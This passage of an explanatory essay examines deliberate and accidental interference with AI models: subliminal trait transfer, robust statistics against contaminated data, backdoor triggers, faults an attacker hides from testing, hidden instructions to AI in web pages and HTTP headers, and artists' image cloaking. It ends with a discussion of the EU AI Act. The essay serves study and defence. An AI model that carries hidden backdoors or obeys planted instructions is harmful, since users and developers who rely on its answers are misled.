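For the effect to appear, the student's standing instructions also had to be similar in training and testing. At rank 32, replacing instructions that called the model Qwen with ones that called it ChatGPT reduced mentions of wolves from 50% to 20%. The team found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That fits their results for open models, but the effect was also reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. We therefore can't yet say that only LoRA produces it.

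*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that the effect could happen by accident or be used for data poisoning. An accident seems most likely inside a company that uses one version of a model to write training data for another. It seems less likely through the open web, which mixes text from many models and people. The company behind the drug D chatbot used a larger model to write its sample answers, so a hidden preference would probably not have transferred easily.

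Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that combines models trained on several datasets for the same task. This can keep a trait out of the combined answers if only a minority of the datasets carry it, but the models trained on those datasets still learn it. Xie and Hu review experiments that cover only one transfer from teacher to student, and they call for research into whether traits survive several.

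## Does it matter whether the interference was deliberate?

A preference hidden in lists of numbers has the same effect on a model whether a company passed it on by accident or an attacker planted it, because training uses only the data. So intent is irrelevant in some respects, at least to the engineer who has to protect the system. A simple statistical model shows how far this is true.

### When part of the data can be anything

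In the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, most of the data is clean and the rest is arbitrary:

$$P = (1-\epsilon)X + \epsilon N$$

Here $X$ is the clean distribution, $N$ is the contamination and $\epsilon$ is its share. The contamination could come from a saboteur, a faulty sensor or a clerk's mistake. A method that works for every possible $N$ works for all three, so its user doesn't need to know which one caused it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a stronger version of this model, in which an adversary inspects the data and then replaces up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of it, with $\epsilon$ below one half.

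Suppose a laboratory takes 100 measurements with a mean of 50, and an attacker changes five typical ones to 1,050. The mean rises to 100, and bigger numbers could raise it without limit. The median barely moves. The attacker can shift it most by replacing the five lowest measurements with very high ones, which moves it five places up the original order, or about an eighth of a standard deviation if the measurements follow a bell curve.

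Now suppose there is no attacker, but the instrument reads 10 too low every time. The median and the mean are then both 10 too low, and no single measurement looks odd. Robust statistics can therefore resist a minority of maliciously altered measurements, but they can't correct a bias that most measurements share. The hospital that used spending as a measure of need had this kind of bias, since every bill from group B understated the patient's illness in the same way.

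Even when only a minority of the data is fake, the protection has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose 55% of the answers to a survey are "yes" and 10% of the answers are fake. If every fake answer is a "yes", half of the honest people said yes. If every fake answer is a "no", 61% of them did. Both cases produce the same data, so you couldn't tell them apart even with a billion answers.

Knowing the cause would help here. If the fake answers came from people who pressed buttons at random, about half of those answers would be "yes", and the honest share would be close to 56%. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model quite pessimistic because reasonable assumptions about the contamination often allow better estimates. Such assumptions may be safe when a statistician can rule out an attacker who would exploit them.

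Data with many features is harder to protect. Taking the median of each feature separately leaves a small error in every one, and these errors can add up like the tiny changes that misled the linear model with 10,000 features. If each of those features is off by an eighth of a standard deviation, the total distance from the truth is 12.5 standard deviations. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that bad data points may be impossible to pick out individually even when they move the mean a lot. They also describe newer algorithms whose error does not grow with the number of features.

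*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers the case where most of the data is bad. A learning program can then produce only a short list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth, and a small amount of verified data can help choose between them. The method works because bad data that strongly affects the result looks different from the good data and forms its own cluster. But it needs some good data, so if all the hospital's records contain the same fault, the right answer won't be on the list.

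A minority of the whole dataset can also be a majority of the relevant examples. The 250 backdoor documents, for instance, were a majority of the texts containing the trigger phrase. The same could be true of the false sentence about drug D. Robust statistics protects averages over the whole dataset, so it offers little help in either case.

### Who responds to a fix?

The best argument for caring about intent is that attackers react. If a developer blocks the shop's page about drug D, the shop can reword the claim, move it to another site or show it only to AI systems. When a hospital adds a field for alcohol use to its forms, nobody is trying to get around the fix, so it should keep working.

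Attackers can also choose which questions trigger a fault. If an accidental fault affects 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot, a tester who tries 1,000 random questions will almost certainly find it. If an attacker confines a fault to one question in a million, the same test has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Accidental faults can be just as rare, as the satire about eating rocks showed, but nobody designs them to escape testing. A low error rate on random questions is therefore better evidence of safety from accidents than from attacks.

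However, people with no interest in AI adapt too. Suppose a search system starts to ignore pages full of superlatives. Shops that happen to use plainer language will get more visitors, and other shops will copy them, even though none of them is trying to beat the filter. The Pravda network keeps adding web addresses, which weakens a blocklist whether the network's operators want to reach chatbots or people. A process that nobody directs can also react to a correction. When the bank in the earlier example corrected its forecast of defaults, its interest rates rose and more borrowers defaulted.

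When choosing a defence, a developer should therefore ask whether the source of the problem will adapt to it. Intent is useful evidence about that, but so are financial and political incentives, which are often easier to observe. A seller who profits from a false claim will probably find a new way to spread it, whether or not the seller knows anything about language models.

Knowing whether the interference was deliberate still helps investigators decide what to check next. Someone who deliberately planted one false page may well have planted others, so it makes sense to search for more work by the same person. If the cause was an accident, such as a field missing from a form, it makes more sense to check the other forms.

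### What investigators can establish about cause

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, when somebody collected it and how they changed it. A good record could show that the false sentence about drug D came from the shop and not from the forum. Such a record is less useful once text has spread to other sites, as happened with the wording of Chinese state media.

Sometimes where a text appears shows who put it there. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 hidden instructions in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Ordinary visitors can't write there, so the site's operator probably added them. The wording was a weaker clue, because 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions and anyone can copy a template.

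Investigators can also try to trace an answer back to particular training examples. The influence of an example $z$ on an answer is the difference that leaving it out would make:

$$I(z) = f(\text{all data}) - f(\text{all data except } z)$$

Here $f$ could be the probability that the trained model gives the false answer. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example, so in practice investigators estimate the influence. Even exact values can mislead. Suppose ten pages discuss drug D and alcohol, six of them contain the false sentence, and the chatbot repeats whatever most pages claim. Removing any one of the six leaves five false pages against four true ones, so the answer stays the same. Each false page therefore has zero influence, although together the six caused the mistake. An investigator would have to remove the pages in groups, and the number of possible groups grows very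 quickly with the number of pages.

Controlled retraining gives the clearest evidence. A researcher trains two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the suspect data and one without it, preferably several times to allow for chance. The experiment that trained a small model on Chinese state media worked this way. Doing the same with a leading commercial model usually costs too much, so researchers have to assume that a small model responds to the data much as a large one would. Causes outside the model's parameters, such as the instructions that made Grok praise Hitler, are much cheaper to test.

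All of this depends on records from the time of the incident, including the model's version, its instructions and the pages it retrieved. Without them, people can later become more confident about what happened than the evidence allows, as they did about what Tay learned from Twitter users.

None of these methods shows why somebody wrote a sentence. The purpose is fairly clear when the text addresses an AI system directly, as the "Summarize with AI" prompts did. It is much less clear when the text could also persuade people, which is why it remained unclear in the dispute over data voids whether the Pravda network was targeting chatbots. Sometimes investigators can't even tell from the data which part of it is fake, as in the survey example. In these cases they need other evidence, such as payments, account records or internal messages.

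### Interference that people defend

Someone who interferes with a model deliberately isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Artists, for example, alter their own pictures to stop other people from training a model to copy their style. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it, so that a model fine-tuned on the picture learns a different style. In its developers' tests, the tool made imitations markedly less successful. Artists were also willing to accept fairly large changes to their work, because they thought having their style stolen would be devastating.

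Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. With ordinary image processing that predated the tools, they could make imitations that people found as good as those based on unprotected art. Just using a different fine-tuning program weakened Glaze considerably.

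Paid online workers compared the images, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that the workers missed, but Hönig and colleagues point out that customers are often not artists either.

Glaze's developers responded with a version that protects against the specific methods in the study. But an artist can't update a picture somebody has already downloaded, and the person copying it can wait for a better method. This gives the imitator the advantage that attackers usually have over defenders. The tools may still deter people who won't make the effort to get around them, but Hönig and colleagues make a good case that they give artists a false sense of security.

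#### Acting as a group

Groups can also coordinate changes to their data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied this by training a language model to tag almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform with skills. The imagined group added an unusual mark to its members' résumés and, in one version, also changed their skill labels, to teach the model to connect the mark with a chosen skill.

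Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for almost perfect success. When the group could change only the text and not the labels, it needed a few hundred. For a perfectly trained model, the success rate $S$ is at least

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

where $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data and $\xi$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the mark. $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly those résumés point to a different label. If one ordinary résumé in 100,000 has the mark, a group of about one person in 10,000 can be sure of 90% success even when $\Delta$ is 1. If one in 100 has it, the guarantee requires about 9% of people.

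This is technically very close to planting a backdoor, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, but they call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". They argue that freelancers are legitimately pursuing their own interests against a company whose interests differ. That is a reasonable defence if the platform treats its workers badly and they have no other way to influence it. It is less convincing for a client, who may hire someone because of a tag that the model assigned based on a mark rather than a skill. Freelancers outside the group could also lose work.

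Real groups would also find it harder than the experiment suggests, because the researchers edited the résumés themselves and didn't have to organise anyone. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) notes the problem of free-riding, in which people leave the effort to others and share the benefit. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) notes that altering data may expose members to risk, so they will want some assurance of success before they start.

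Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% in some cases when a second group acted at the same time. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) show how a group can calculate a bound on its success with only partial knowledge of the others. They tested these bounds on synthetic data and US Census data, so this evidence also comes from simulations.

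People can also withhold their data, which researchers call a data strike. In the contamination model, strikers only remove clean data. If a random 5% of users leave, the remaining data will look much the same, so the model will hardly change. A strike has more effect when the strikers' data is scarce. For example, if all 50 pregnant patients withdrew from a medical study of 1,000 people, the developer would have no data to learn about pregnancy from. But the resulting model would be worst for pregnant patients, so the strike could harm the strikers themselves.

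Protective measures can also harm bystanders. If an illustrator hides text on a page instructing AI systems to report an error, it may keep a data collector away, but it could stop a blind visitor's assistant from describing the page. Many site owners' hidden instructions carry this risk. Altering a picture is easier to justify because it mainly affects people who train a model on the artist's work.

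### What EU law requires

Siva Kumar and colleagues separated intentional from unintentional failures partly so that lawyers and policymakers could distinguish between causes. The European Union's AI Act makes this distinction to some extent. Its main rules on data and security, Articles 10 and 15, apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The table follows the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* and *Article 15*.

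| Provision | What providers must deal with | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 10** | The origin of data, assumptions about what it measures, gaps, and biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination | No |
| **Article 15(4)** | Errors and faults, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning | No |
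| **Article 15(5)** | Attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system, including data poisoning, poisoned model components and adversarial examples | Yes |

Article 10 is well suited to the hospital algorithm. A provider has to state what its data are supposed to measure, which should at least make someone ask whether spending is a good measure of need. The data must also be sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Two of the provisions mention feedback loops, and according to a recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, bias from historical data can gradually grow and amplify discrimination. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as a source of distribution shift, along with ordinary changes such as a new X-ray machine.

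Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the rest.

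The rules will apply to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A company could therefore start selling a biased hiring tool to private employers in November 2027, and if it never significantly changed the design, neither article would apply. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still would.

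The amendment did bring one change into force early. Finding bias often requires sensitive data, such as the patients' race that researchers needed to examine the hospital algorithm. Article 10 had allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The new rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

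Another change links Article 15 to the EU's general law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets certain conditions in it also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Ordinary product security can protect a model file from tampering, but how well compliance with that law protects against poisoned data will depend on what assessors check.

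The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also be hard to apply. A person who uses the coin-flip trick to vote for false answers has an account and presses a button that the company provides. A court might still call the voter unauthorised, for example because the company's terms forbid manipulation. If it didn't, the company would still owe its users some protection under the duty about errors, which requires a system to be "as resilient as possible".

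Both articles should eventually apply to the drug D chatbot if the law classifies it as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A general chatbot that gives the same wrong answer may well fall outside them. Article 10 concerns data for training, validation and testing, so it would cover the false sentence in the fine-tuning examples more clearly than the same sentence on a page the chatbot finds in a search. Both articles place their duties on the provider, not on the shop or the person who made the joke.
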